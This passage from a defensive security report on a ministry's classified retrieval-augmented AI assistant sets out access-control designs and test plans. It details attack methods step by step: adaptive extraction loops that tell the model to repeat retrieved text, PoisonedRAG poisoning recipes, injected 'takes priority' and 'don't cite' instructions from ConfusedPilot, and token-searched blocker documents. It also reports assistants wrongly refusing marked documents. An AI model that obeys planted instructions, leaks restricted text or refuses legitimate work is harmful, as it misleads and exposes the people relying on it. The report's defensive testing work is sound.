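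A label lower than SECRET would be reasonable if the ministry could show that its embeddings reveal nothing. An inversion test can find a leak, but it can't show that there is none, because a later method might recover text that the tested one missed. People who run these systems fairly object that embeddings are unreadable, that inversion of long chunks is imperfect, and that a SECRET label makes it harder to send an index to the supplier when something breaks.

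American rules already point towards the stricter treatment. Executive Order 13526 covers generating classified information "in new form" and requires the new material to carry the markings of its source. The order doesn't mention embeddings, but a list of numbers from which software can recover an officer's name and a station's location fits the description well. An unapproved embedding service, or a monitoring tool that collects embeddings on a lower-classification network, would therefore cause a spillage even if no readable sentence left the pipeline.

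## Can a user obtain text above their clearance?

A user can obtain text above their clearance if the pipeline searches with wider permissions than the user has and doesn't filter out what they aren't cleared to see. For example, if the application searches under a service account that can read all 9,000 documents, the ministry's fisheries officer, who is cleared to CONFIDENTIAL, can get chunks at any level by asking about patrols, without attacking the system. Security engineers call such an application a confused deputy because it uses its own wide permissions on behalf of someone who has few.

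Users can often obtain text above their clearance when the search is unrestricted. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested the stored memories of AI assistants, found that unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82,266 of 100,000 prompts. In *ARBITER* (2025), a study of role-based filtering, pipelines with no filter were only 42% to 46% accurate on access control. Each figure depends on how much forbidden material its test store held, so neither predicts the ministry's rate.

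The permission check must take the officer's identity from his login session. If the application reads it from a field that his browser fills in, he can change it. Testers should try altering the user name in captured requests, calling the search service directly, and claiming a higher rank in the question itself. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a design in which claiming a higher rank can't work, because a gate between the assistant and the document store applies a policy written by someone outside the system and never reads the text of the request.

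Checking only the user's permissions isn't always enough, because other people may read the output. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers this problem in assistants that draft email replies and in tools where several people write one document. If the TOP SECRET negotiator and the fisheries officer share a draft, a search run with the negotiator's permissions can show the officer MERIDIAN text, so the search should cover only documents that both are allowed to read.

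### Where to check permission

| Design | How far forbidden text gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | It stays in the store | Every chunk needs a correct label |
| Filter after the search | The application receives it, then discards it | Results run short, and one bug exposes the text |
| Separate indexes | It stays in an index that the search never opens | There are many indexes, and results to merge |
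| Instruction to the model | The model reads it | The model may not comply |

Filtering before the search is an established idea. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposed using roles and clearance levels as filters in the vector store. For the fisheries officer, the store would rank only the 3,600 CONFIDENTIAL documents in no compartment. Filtering doesn't necessarily make the search worse. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, users recovered more of the relevant material they were entitled to with filtering than with unrestricted search. The gain was 0.298 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

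Filtering after the search is the easiest design to build, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it insufficient alone. The store has already released the chunk, and only the filter keeps it from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites an experiment in which this design exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. The filter may have removed the text before users could read it, but a log or an error message could have captured it first. The same survey cites a test in which the database checked permission on every row, which cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Zero leaks in 1,000 queries is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the ministry should inspect the permission rule as well as count failures.

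Separate indexes give the strongest boundary, but the number needed grows quickly. The ministry needs nine. If one document could belong to several compartments, each new compartment would double the number of possible groups. Three levels and ten compartments would allow 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 groups, though most would be empty.

The designs combine well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a filter before the search, a second filter behind it, and a separate area for its most restricted class. The ministry could keep a separate store for each compartment, filter by level inside each store, and check the results again before they reach the model. If the second check finds anything to remove, the first has failed, and the software should raise an alarm.

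Instructing the model to withhold text isn't an access control, because the model's compliance varies with the phrasing of the question, the other text in the prompt and often chance. An access control gives the same decision for the same user and document however the user phrases the question. The secret text is also already in the prompt and its log by the time the model responds. Mu and colleagues note that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain a model once it has the context.

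Using a model to judge permissions has a similar weakness. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, ARBITER's model-based filter was right on 85% of 389 queries, so about 58 decisions were wrong, and a simple static filter scored better on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Accuracy also varied widely between models. With output filtering alone, *ARBITER* measured 82% accuracy for Qwen2.5 and 52% for DeepSeek-r1. In another system the survey covers, recall fell to 74.35% when users left out the project's name, as a careful insider would. Newer models would probably do better, but an official still couldn't inspect the decision rule. An instruction to withhold text is fine as an extra layer, as long as nobody relies on it.

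### The empty result

Suppose the retriever returns five chunks for each question. The fisheries officer overhears the codename GREY HERON and asks the pipeline about it, and the five nearest chunks are all SECRET. If the pipeline filters after the search, it removes all five and he gets nothing.

He then tries BLUE OTTER, a name he made up, and gets five chunks about wildlife surveys. A nearest-neighbour search returns the closest matches, however poor, so ordinary questions return five chunks. The officer can conclude that GREY HERON is real and that the ministry has documents about it above his clearance, although he hasn't read any SECRET text.

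He can also learn which radar station the project concerns by asking 40 harmless-looking questions. The number of missing chunks equals the number of forbidden ones among the nearest five, so he can add the name of each of the ministry's 40 stations to his question in turn and watch the count. For most stations, two or three permitted chunks might come back. For Cape Orrin none do, because SECRET chunks that mention both the project and the station outrank everything else.

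Filtering before the search avoids this. The store ranks only chunks that the officer may read, so searches for GREY HERON and BLUE OTTER both return five chunks. Separate indexes have the same effect. With either method, the model can accurately answer that the search found nothing relevant in the documents available to him, whether the codename is real or invented.

Repairs to the after-search design are less reliable. The retriever could fetch 20 chunks and keep the first five permitted ones, which works until more than 15 of the 20 are forbidden. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, a filter with a 20-item window recovered exactly as much as authorisation before ranking, but the tests had only eight distracting items, too few to fill the window. A project with 50 SECRET chunks could fill it. The retriever could instead keep fetching until it has five permitted chunks, but then a question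 about a real codename takes longer to answer, and the delay could reveal that the codename is real. Instructing the model to withhold forbidden material is worse still, because a reply that it can't discuss GREY HERON confirms that the name means something. A notice that the system has hidden some results also confirms this.

Suggestions can leak in the same way. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on models that query structured business data, says that the system must check permissions before it shows a user a list of possible matches. The ministry's search box shouldn't complete "GREY H" for someone who isn't allowed to know the rest.

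The leak can return in two ways even when the product is advertised as filtering before the search. First, some stores accept a filter in the query but apply it late. Approximate searches in pgvector, the extension that lets PostgreSQL hold embeddings, have by default collected 40 candidates and then applied the filter. If the officer may read 10% of the candidates, about four remain, and around a codename perhaps none. Second, many pipelines run keyword search alongside embeddings. Keyword search usually gives more weight to rare words, and if it counts rarity across the whole store, hidden documents change the order of the visible ones. Separate indexes with separate word counts fix both problems.

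Testers can measure how much the responses still reveal about forbidden documents. They take 200 codenames that appear only in documents forbidden to the officer, pair each with an invented name that appears in no document, and query the system about both with the officer's access. A tester who sees only the two responses then compares the number of sources, the wording and the time taken, and guesses which name is real. Random guessing would get about 100 of the 200 right, and would get 114 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score of 130 would show that the responses differ.

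### Stale labels, shared caches and response times

Every filter depends on the chunks' labels. If the splitter drops the marking from a TOP SECRET chunk, a filter that excludes TOP SECRET will still return it, but a filter that allows only CONFIDENTIAL won't. The ministry should therefore write filters as lists of allowed labels, and hold back any chunk whose label is missing or unknown. A chunk that covers parts of two paragraphs should get the higher of their markings.

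Wrong labels are harder to catch than missing ones because they look valid. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites work in which defences for hybrid graph retrieval stayed vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted. The testers can, for example, mark 45 of the 900 TOP SECRET documents as CONFIDENTIAL and count how many the ingestion checks catch before the officer's account can find them.

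Labels that were right at ingestion can become wrong later. If a security officer upgrades a report from CONFIDENTIAL to SECRET in the records system, its chunks keep the old label until the pipeline updates them. Permissions also change when people join or leave, and the amount of updating this requires depends on how the ministry stores them. LANTERN has 1,800 documents, which makes 90,000 chunks at 50 per document. If every chunk carried a list of authorised names, the software would have to rewrite all 90,000 whenever someone joined or left. If each chunk carries only the word LANTERN and the retriever looks up the members in a live directory, only the directory entry needs updating.

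To measure how long access lasts after it is revoked, the team removes an account from LANTERN and repeats a LANTERN query every minute until the results stop. The delay may be hours if the application caches group memberships. The team should also remove an account in the middle of a conversation, because the conversation history may still supply SECRET chunks fetched before the removal, even if the retriever blocks new ones.

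A cache can show users text above their clearance even when the retriever works correctly. Some applications save each answer with the embedding of its question and reuse the answer when someone asks something similar. Suppose a LANTERN analyst asks when Cape Orrin will close for repairs, and the application saves the reply. An hour later the fisheries officer asks nearly the same question. The application shows him the saved answer without running a search, so it never checks his permissions. The cache has to store the permissions behind each answer and reuse the answer only for someone with the same permissions, or the ministry can switch answer caching off. The testers should ask from the cleared account first, then from the officer's account in slightly different words, because they will miss the fault if they ask in the other order.

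Model servers may also cache the partial results of processing a long prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text. The second user doesn't see the first user's text, but a faster reply can reveal that someone recently sent the same opening. ANSSI recommends checking AI systems for side channels, such as time and energy consumption, that might let an attacker rebuild a response. It also advises that models share graphics processors only if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements. The ministry could apply that rule to caches by keeping a separate one for each set of permissions.

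A user can detect small differences in response time by asking many questions. Suppose questions about real codenames take 1.3 seconds on average and questions about invented ones take 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds for each. Comparing one question of each kind reveals almost nothing. With 100 of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/100) = 0.042 seconds, so the gap of 0.2 seconds is nearly five standard errors. Delaying every reply to match the slowest would hide the gap, but searching only permitted chunks removes its cause without making users wait longer.

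### Working out whether a document exists

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular document is in the store. The document's presence can itself be secret. If a foreign service holds a stolen draft of a border proposal and learns that the ministry's MERIDIAN collection contains the same text, it knows that the draft is genuine.

Xu and colleagues describe several methods for testing whether a document is in the store using only questions to the pipeline. One compares the candidate text with what the pipeline generates. Another asks natural questions that the pipeline can answer only if the document is there, so it looks like normal use. Images are exposed too. *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (2026) examines an attack in which a user submits a picture and a prompt through the ordinary interface to find out whether the picture is in the store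 and to recover its caption. At the ministry, the picture might show a radar mast and the caption might give its location.

These studies mostly treat the store as one private collection that all users query. At the ministry, the result should depend on who is asking. If the negotiator asks about a MERIDIAN document that she is allowed to read, she learns nothing from membership inference that she couldn't learn from a search. If the officer asks about the same document and the filter removes it before the search, the document has no influence on his answer, so he should do no better than chance at guessing whether it is in the store. If he does better, there is another channel, perhaps an empty result, a cache, a time difference, or a model trained on the whole store. ANSSI recommends training a model only on data that its users can legitimately access, and the same advice makes sense for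 a retriever or a ranking model.

Defences that blur the signal reduce the pipeline's accuracy somewhat. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites an experiment in which a method of building the store with differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output) cut the accuracy of membership inference from 70.22% to 53.60%, while accuracy on the pipeline's task fell by 2.6%. These defences suit a collection that everyone may search but whose individual records nobody may identify. For documents the user shouldn't reach, correct authorisation gives stronger protection with less loss of accuracy.

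### Extracting text through the chat window

An attacker who knows what to look for can attempt targeted extraction. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025) reports an extraction rate of over 91% when the store covered one subject and 83% when it covered several. Its method breaks up queries to bring out differences between responses, then uses those differences to identify sentences from private documents. In its case studies, prompts that guide the model towards safer answers cut the exposure of sensitive sentences by 65%.

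*RAG-CT* (2026) describes a newer defence that checks the search results for signs of a targeted query. It is based on the observation that ordinary questions tend to match several related records about equally well, while malicious ones tend to single out one. For example, suppose the software turns the match scores of five chunks into shares that add up to 1. An ordinary question might give 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. The entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread, is about 2.3 bits, and the margin between the top two shares is 0.01. A targeted query might give 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, with an entropy of about 0.65 bits and a margin of 0.86.

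Legitimate questions at a ministry are often precise. An analyst who asks about the March repairs at Cape Orrin also singles out one report. The score could alert a person to an account that asks such questions all day, but the ministry would have to measure the false alarms on its own staff's questions before using the score to block anyone.

Adaptive extraction doesn't require the attacker to know what the store contains. Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, in *Pirates of the RAG*, a conference paper from 2025, automated it with software that runs on a home computer. Their program could send questions and read answers, and had no access to the retriever, the model or the embeddings. It works in a loop:

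1. It starts with one common word as a topic.
2. A small language model writes a query around up to three topics, and the program adds a command to repeat the retrieved text.
3. The program saves any new passages in the answer and extracts further topics from them.
4. It lowers the score of topics that bring back passages it already has, and favours the others.
5. It stops when every topic has a score of zero.

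The targets were three pipelines with 1,000 chunks each. The paper counts a chunk as leaked if the stolen version scores at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. Some of the copies therefore match the original only roughly.

| Store | Leaked in 300 attacks | Leaked without a limit | Attacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 56.2% | 95.8% | 4,305 |
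| Encyclopedia articles | 20.1% | 78.8% | 9,805 |
| Biomedical research | 27.4% | 88.8% | 8,155 |

Each attack may take more than one query, because it tries up to four versions of the command until one works. Adapting to the answers mattered most over the long run. With 300 attacks on the encyclopedia store, a method with a fixed list of questions did slightly better (20.6%), but it couldn't produce new questions when the list ran out.

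The attack takes little time. Preparing a query took 11 to 15 seconds on average, so the 4,305 attacks on the medical store needed about 16 hours of preparation, plus the time to get the answers. Di Maio and colleagues tested one defence, the safety filter Llama Guard, and found that it had significant limitations against adaptive leakage. They also argue that limiting the number of queries only slows the attack. With a limit of 100 a day, the attack on the medical store would have taken at least 43 days. The delay is worthwhile if somebody watches the logs, because few analysts have a reason to retrieve nearly every document they can reach.

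The targets were small open models from 2024. Stronger models may refuse more often to repeat their input, but that would help less than it seems, because Xu and colleagues describe another attack, IKEA, that extracts knowledge without explicit jailbreaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* shows that blocking quotation doesn't solve the problem either. Its experiment used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, each with three hidden facts to find. A guard removed any passage that matched eight consecutive words or word fragments of a protected source, which cut long verbatim copying to zero. An attacker who could ask three questions, each adapted to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the facts from Qwen3-8B (confidence interval 36.7% to 60.8%).

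A filter's effectiveness can also depend on the language of the question. The survey describes one that blocked extraction prompts in English but still allowed 7.5% leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. A ministry that expects attacks from foreign services should test in their languages.

None of these percentages measures how much text an attacker can obtain above their clearance. The stores in *Pirates of the RAG* had no clearances, so the program extracted what the retriever would return to any user. At the ministry, a correct filter before the search limits each user to the documents they are cleared to read. The fisheries officer may read 3,600 of the 9,000 documents, so even a perfect extraction attack from his account would get 40% of the store and nothing above his clearance. The negotiator's limit is 7,200 documents, or 80%.

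The ministry should therefore report, for each account, how many canaries the testers recovered that the account is entitled to read and how many that it is not. Suppose the testers run an adaptive attack as the fisheries officer, who is entitled to 20 of the 180 canaries. If they recover 18 of the 20 and none of the other 160, access control has held, but a disloyal officer could copy nearly everything he may read. Limits on volume and alarms on unusually broad reading address that risk. If the testers recover even one of the 160, the filter has failed, and limits on volume won't fix it. A single figure for the share of all canaries recovered would not distinguish between these two problems.

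Research offers little guidance on the loyal-looking insider. Only 16 of the 118 studies in *Protection Is Not One Event* model an authorised user.

### Harmless items that add up to a secret

A user can also learn something above their clearance by combining documents they are allowed to read. Section 1.7(e) of US Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship". That association must meet the order's standards for classification and not already be revealed by the individual items. A later order could change the wording, so a department's security officer should check the text in force before the test.

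The clause covers unclassified items, but the same reasoning applies from one classification level to the next. Suppose three CONFIDENTIAL documents at the ministry record that a crane will arrive at Cape Orrin on 14 March, that two radar technicians have hotel rooms nearby until the 29th, and that the mobile radar that normally covers for the station is away for an overhaul. Together they reveal a two-week gap in coastal surveillance, which is SECRET. A user cleared for CONFIDENTIAL passes every permission check, and the pipeline may combine the facts in its answer if the user asks what is happening at Cape Orrin in March.

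Reviewers can't check every combination in advance, because the officer's 3,600 documents contain about 6.5 million pairs and 7.8 billion groups of three. But they can write down the combinations they already worry about, such as a station, a date and the loss of the station's backup, and have the testers plant examples.

An attacker can spread such an inference over several conversations, so checking each answer separately will miss it. Of 56 defences, Xu and colleagues found only two that protect against an attacker who explores unknown content over many queries. One of them, DP-SynRAG, replaces the real store with a synthetic one made under differential privacy, so users can ask any number of questions without using more of the privacy budget. The synthetic store could suit questions about general patterns, but an analyst who needs the exact dates of a repair can't rely on it.

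The other comes from *SEAL-Tag* (Xie, Li and Cheng, 2026), which deals with personal data, such as details that identify someone only when an attacker links them. The system builds a table of the personal information involved in an answer. It then uses a probabilistic circuit, a model designed to make probability calculations tractable, to decide from the table how to handle the answer. According to Xu and colleagues, the system combines this evidence across a sequence of queries, and the evaluation includes linking attacks, adaptive extraction and attempts to falsify the table.

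The ministry could borrow the idea by having software record which sensitive elements each user had already received, and stop for human review when the next answer would complete a listed combination. This would be harder than tracking personal data, because names and telephone numbers have recognisable forms, while a crane delivery becomes sensitive only in context. It would also fail if two officers each asked half the questions and compared notes. If the pipeline answered questions about the crane and the hotel but refused to discuss the mobile radar, the refusal would reveal which piece mattered, much as the empty result did for GREY HERON.

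## Can a planted document control the answers?

A planted document can control an answer if the retriever selects it for the user's question and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Such poisoning is the most studied threat in the literature that Mu and colleagues reviewed, accounting for 28.4% of the papers.

Access controls don't prevent poisoning. Users with higher clearance can read more folders, which gives an attacker more places to plant a document that could reach them. For example, a LANTERN analyst with SECRET clearance may also read the CONFIDENTIAL folder that the ministry's contractor can write to, so the contractor's memo about Cape Orrin can appear in her results.

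### How PoisonedRAG meets the two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built each planted passage from two parts, one for each condition. They started with the part that misleads the model:

1. GPT-4 writes about 30 words that present the false answer as fact.
2. A program asks a language model the target question, with only this text as evidence.
3. If the model doesn't give the false answer, GPT-4 writes a new version. On average, one to three attempts were enough.
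4. The program puts the target question itself in front of the text, because nothing resembles a question more closely than the same question.

The fourth step gets the passage retrieved. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can instead compute changes to the opening words that bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's. This took about 26 seconds per passage and usually made little difference to the success rate.

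Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public stores: Natural Questions (2,681,468 passages) and HotpotQA (5,233,329), both drawn from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO (8,841,823), drawn from web pages. For each store, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five passages per question, the same number the retriever returned at a time. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across all eight models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2, the rate ranged from 88% to 97% on Natural Questions.

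Planting each part alone shows why the attack needs both.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: share of retrieved passages that were planted | Natural Questions: attack success | MS-MARCO: share of retrieved passages that were planted | MS-MARCO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| False statement only | 48% | 69% | 36% | 57% |
| Both | 96% | 97% | 89% | 91% |

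Planted documents containing only the question filled the search results but gave the model nothing false to repeat. Those containing only the false statement were persuasive, but often didn't reach the model. HotpotQA was an exception because the false statement was so close to the question's subject that the retriever found it 99% of the time without the question attached, and the attack always succeeded.

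The attacker in these experiments knew the question in advance and could write to the store. Those are strong assumptions, although the attacker didn't need to read the store or query the model. Knowing the exact wording mattered less than knowing the subject. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. A contractor who services radar sets, for example, can easily guess that someone will ask when a station closes for repairs.

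The 97% is somewhat generous. The automatic scoring counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the model had attributed it to an alternate universe. When people checked the replies, GPT-4's figure fell from 97% to 92%. The attacker had also supplied nearly everything the model read. In a separate measurement on Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted:

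| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

With one false passage among four genuine ones, the model still gave the planted answer about half the time. The results might be worse for a ministry. A model has often learned the answer to a general-knowledge question in training and can sometimes give it despite the planted text, but it has never seen the repair schedule for Cape Orrin.

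A large store offers little protection against this attack, which succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Testing on the ministry's small corpus therefore probably doesn't overstate this attack's success rate much, though it could overstate that of cruder attacks. Routine quality checks are also unlikely to reveal the planted text. Of 1,000 unrelated questions, 0.3% retrieved a planted passage, and none got a different answer because of it.

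### One passage, or a question nobody has asked yet

Later research has relaxed both assumptions about what the attacker needs. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which plants only one passage per question and outperformed existing attacks on several datasets. A reviewer is less likely to notice one passage than five, and a single passage evades any rule that flags several similar documents arriving together.

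Other attacks don't require knowing the question in advance, and Xu and colleagues describe three of them. GASLITE tunes a passage to rank highly for unseen questions about a chosen concept. UniC-RAG groups many possible questions and writes a small set of texts to cover each group. MIRAGE invents users with different interests and generates the questions they would probably ask. Some methods instead tie the planted text to a trigger, such as the name Cape Orrin at the ministry, so that the text has no effect until a question includes the trigger.

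An attacker may also want to shift the stance of many answers rather than change one fact. Topic-FlipRAG does this for disputed subjects. The survey lists scores of 0.49 for Qwen2.5 and 0.48 for Llama 3.1, both newer than the models in *PoisonedRAG*. These scores measure how far the answers' stance shifted, so they aren't comparable to success rates. For the sea-border talks in MERIDIAN, a small, consistent bias towards a neighbour's position could do more damage than one wrong date and be harder for an analyst to notice.

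All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so the percentages don't predict what a current model would do. Better models may well reject clumsy passages. But RAG is supposed to make a model rely on retrieved documents over its own memory, and false evidence exploits that. A model that ignored a new document because it contradicted an older one couldn't track a repair schedule. The ministry has to measure the effect on the model it intends to use.

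### Orders and false evidence

A planted memo can contain false evidence, such as the wrong repair date, or an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction to the model. An instruction to disregard all other documents is an injection, even if every fact in the memo is true.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's shared files. The attacker was an employee who could share a document but had no special access. In the paper's example, she wrote a false sales report that contradicted her manager's. This failed because Copilot presented both reports with links to each, so an executive would have seen the conflict.

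She then added a sentence claiming that her report took priority over all others. Wherever she put that sentence in the document, Copilot gave only her figures and left out the genuine report. She also added a sentence asking Copilot not to cite the report, for privacy reasons. Copilot then gave the false figures with no link, so the reader couldn't tell who had written them.

The attack worked because the prompt doesn't separate documents from instructions. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that telling a model to ignore every instruction in a document would make it less useful, since a user may want it to follow a tutorial. The ministry has the same problem with operating procedures, which consist almost entirely of instructions.

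Deleting the planted document didn't stop the attack immediately, because Copilot answered from an index that it updated periodically. It kept using a deleted false report for about 42 seconds and a deleted genuine document for about 164 seconds. If the ministry updates its index every night, the delay could last most of a day. A false answer lasts even longer if someone saves it in a document that the pipeline then ingests.

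*ConfusedPilot* measures delays and gives examples but reports no success rates, and Microsoft may have changed the product since 2024. The paper is good evidence that a commercial assistant with its normal protections could fail in this way, but it gives little indication of how often one fails today. Injected instructions can also make an assistant send data out, as researchers showed in 2025 with EchoLeak, an attack on the same product.

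In *PoisonedRAG*, planted orders succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 97% for false evidence. Much of this gap seems to come from retrieval, because the retriever also found the orders less often, with a retrieval score of 73% compared with 96%. On HotpotQA, where it found almost all of both, the success rates were 93% and 99%. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether models resist orders better than false evidence.

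Planted instructions and planted false facts need different remedies. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still repeat a false date. Checking dates against a second source would not stop the model from following a planted instruction to leave that source out.

### Documents that stop the system from answering

An attacker may only want the system to say nothing. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, did this with a single planted "blocker" document per question. The question itself formed the first part, and this got the document retrieved more than 97% of the time. They tried three ways of writing the rest:

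- **A direct order** to ignore the other documents and give a set refusal. It worked on up to 90% of questions, but the rate depended heavily on the model and the refusal. On one store, Llama-2-7B obeyed 90% of the time when told to plead a lack of information, and 34% when told to say it couldn't give false information.
- **Text by another language model**, written to make a refusal seem reasonable. This was usually the least effective.
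- **Text found by trial and error.** A program starts with 50 meaningless tokens, tries 32 replacements for one of them, keeps whichever brings the reply closest to a refusal, and repeats. It blocked between 28% and 73% of questions on six small and medium open models.

A document made by trial and error contains no instructions, so it may still work against a model trained to ignore instructions in documents. But the attacker needs constant access to the pipeline, because he has to see the reply after each edit. Each round tests 33 versions of the document, and the program needed 160 rounds on average, or about 5,300 queries per blocked question. The ministry's contractor has no account, and if the index updates once a night, 160 rounds would take more than five months. He could prepare the document on his own copy of the pipeline, but only if he knew which model the ministry used. Blocking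 documents made for one open model worked on another at most 19% of the time.

Blockers made directly against larger commercial models also worked on some questions. They succeeded on three of ten questions with GPT-4o-mini, one of ten with GPT-4o and three of ten with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few to compare the models. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to block, probably because their training makes them more likely to refuse. A ministry that chose its model by safety score alone could make this attack easier.

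A false refusal is hard to notice because it can look the same as an accurate reply that the search found nothing relevant. An analyst who gets one has no reason to doubt it and may conclude that Cape Orrin has no closure planned, whereas a wrong date would give her something to check.

The refusals in *ConfusedPilot* came instead from a sentence in the false report that marked it as confidential. Copilot then declined to discuss the subject at all, including the genuine report. Almost every document at the ministry carries a similar marking. If the chosen product reacts to such words, it may refuse many legitimate questions, and an attacker could block a subject just by planting an official-looking warning. The testers should try ordinary marked documents first to see how the product behaves without an attack.

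### How planted text reaches a classified store

A classified store takes in a lot of text from outsiders, so a planted document can get into the pipeline even if an isolated network limits who can connect to it.

| Route | Who may have written the text | Why normal checks can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source reporting | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page | Collectors check whether it is relevant, and may ingest it automatically |
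| Partner documents | Allied staff, or someone who deceived them | The sender is trusted and the markings are valid |
| Captured files | The adversary | The ministry wants them because the adversary wrote them |
| Email | Anyone who knows an address | Archiving is automatic, so nobody decides to admit each message |
| Insiders | Staff and contractors | They are entitled to add documents |

Open sources are easier to tamper with than they look. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Each edit has to last only until the pipeline next collects the page.

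Captured files are the hardest case because an intelligence service can't refuse to read enemy documents. An enemy who expects to lose a laptop can leave files on it for the ministry's software to find. Armies have long used false papers to deceive people, but these files can also contain instructions for the software that a human reader would ignore or never see.

Classification can make the problem worse. If the ministry marks a captured file SECRET to protect how it was obtained, its chunks carry the same label as the ministry's own assessments. The label doesn't indicate whether the text is true, but a busy reader may take it as a sign of quality.

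Any of these files can also contain hidden text, for example in the invisible text layer behind a scanned page. Xu and colleagues list PhantomText Toolkit, a set of tools that hides text in the step where software loads a file. Virus scanners look for harmful code and will usually pass an ordinary sentence. The ministry can turn each page into an image, run character recognition on it, and compare the result with the parser's output. A person needs to review any text that appears only in the parser's output. This check gives many false alarms on poor scans, and it can't detect a false statement that is visible on the page.

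### A test with harmless planted documents

The team can measure the danger without printing or using anything harmful. It picks 40 questions that the pipeline answers correctly from the synthetic corpus, and writes three planted documents for each:

- one with a false but harmless detail, such as the wrong colour for a canteen door;
- one with a harmless order, such as ending the answer with an invented word;
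- one meant to make the model reply that it has no information.

The team then adds each document through all five routes in the table, which makes 40 × 3 × 5 = 600 attempts. It runs them in 15 rounds, each with a clean index and one document per question, so that documents aimed at the same question don't interfere with each other.

For every attempt, the testers record three results separately:

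| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Admitted | The planted text is in the vector store, with its label and source |
| Retrieved | The text is in the captured prompt for the target question |
| Acted on | The answer contains the false detail or the invented word, or wrongly reports no information |

The overall success rate is then:

P(success) = P(admitted) × P(retrieved, if admitted) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

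Suppose the pipeline admits 450 of the 600 documents, retrieves 360 of those, and acts on 90. The rates are 75%, 80% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. A pipeline that admits every document, retrieves 15% of them and acts on every one it retrieves would have the same overall rate, but it would be in much more danger, because an attacker who writes a better opening line could push the success rate towards 100%.

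The team should also put the 150 rejected documents straight into the vector store, and the 90 that weren't retrieved straight into the prompt. Otherwise the team won't know whether the later stages would have stopped these documents if the earlier ones had failed.

The team needs to compare the answer it gets with the planted document against the answer from the clean index and the answer after adding an innocent document of the same length on the same subject. The second comparison is needed because any new document can push a genuine chunk out of the results. Shafran and colleagues made a similar check and found that the blocker's content, not just the loss of a genuine document, caused the refusals.

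Analysts who haven't seen the planted documents should write several versions of each question, since a real attacker would have to guess the wording. The team runs each version several times. A person should check at least a sample of the scores, because automatic matching inflated GPT-4's result in *PoisonedRAG*. The team can then repeat the false-detail test with two, three and five planted documents per question to see how many it takes to make the pipeline repeat the false detail.

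### Checking where a document came from

Provenance checks record who supplied a document and whether anyone has changed it since. A digital signature can prove that a report came from a partner's system, and the pipeline can carry the provenance record through to the citation. Xu and colleagues found little research on defending the stored collection. In their survey, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that start by planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers describe defences that act mainly on the stored collection.

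A provenance check fails when the attacker is a recognised source or has deceived one. The contractor's memo has a genuine signature because he wrote it. The check is still useful because it keeps out forged partner documents and helps investigators identify which other files to examine.

The ministry can also limit one author's influence by having the retriever accept at most one passage per source, so the contractor can't fill all five places. In the Natural Questions measurement above, going from five planted passages to one cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 48%. The rule fails against an attacker with several identities, and it worsens answers to honest questions when the best evidence is all in one long report.

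Captured and open-source material should have its own index, and each answer should show what kind of source it used. An analyst who knows a date came from a captured laptop will treat it differently from one in the ministry's own repair schedule. The separation fails if someone copies a captured passage into an internal briefing, because the pipeline may then treat the copy as the ministry's own work. The source label, like the classification, therefore has to stay with the text when it is copied.

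### Filtering the retrieved text

Many filters flag text that seems abnormal, often by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. This can catch meaningless strings of tokens, but it did badly against *PoisonedRAG* because GPT-4 had written the false statements in good English. A threshold strict enough to catch most of them also rejected a large share of the genuine text. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because each planted passage was worded differently.

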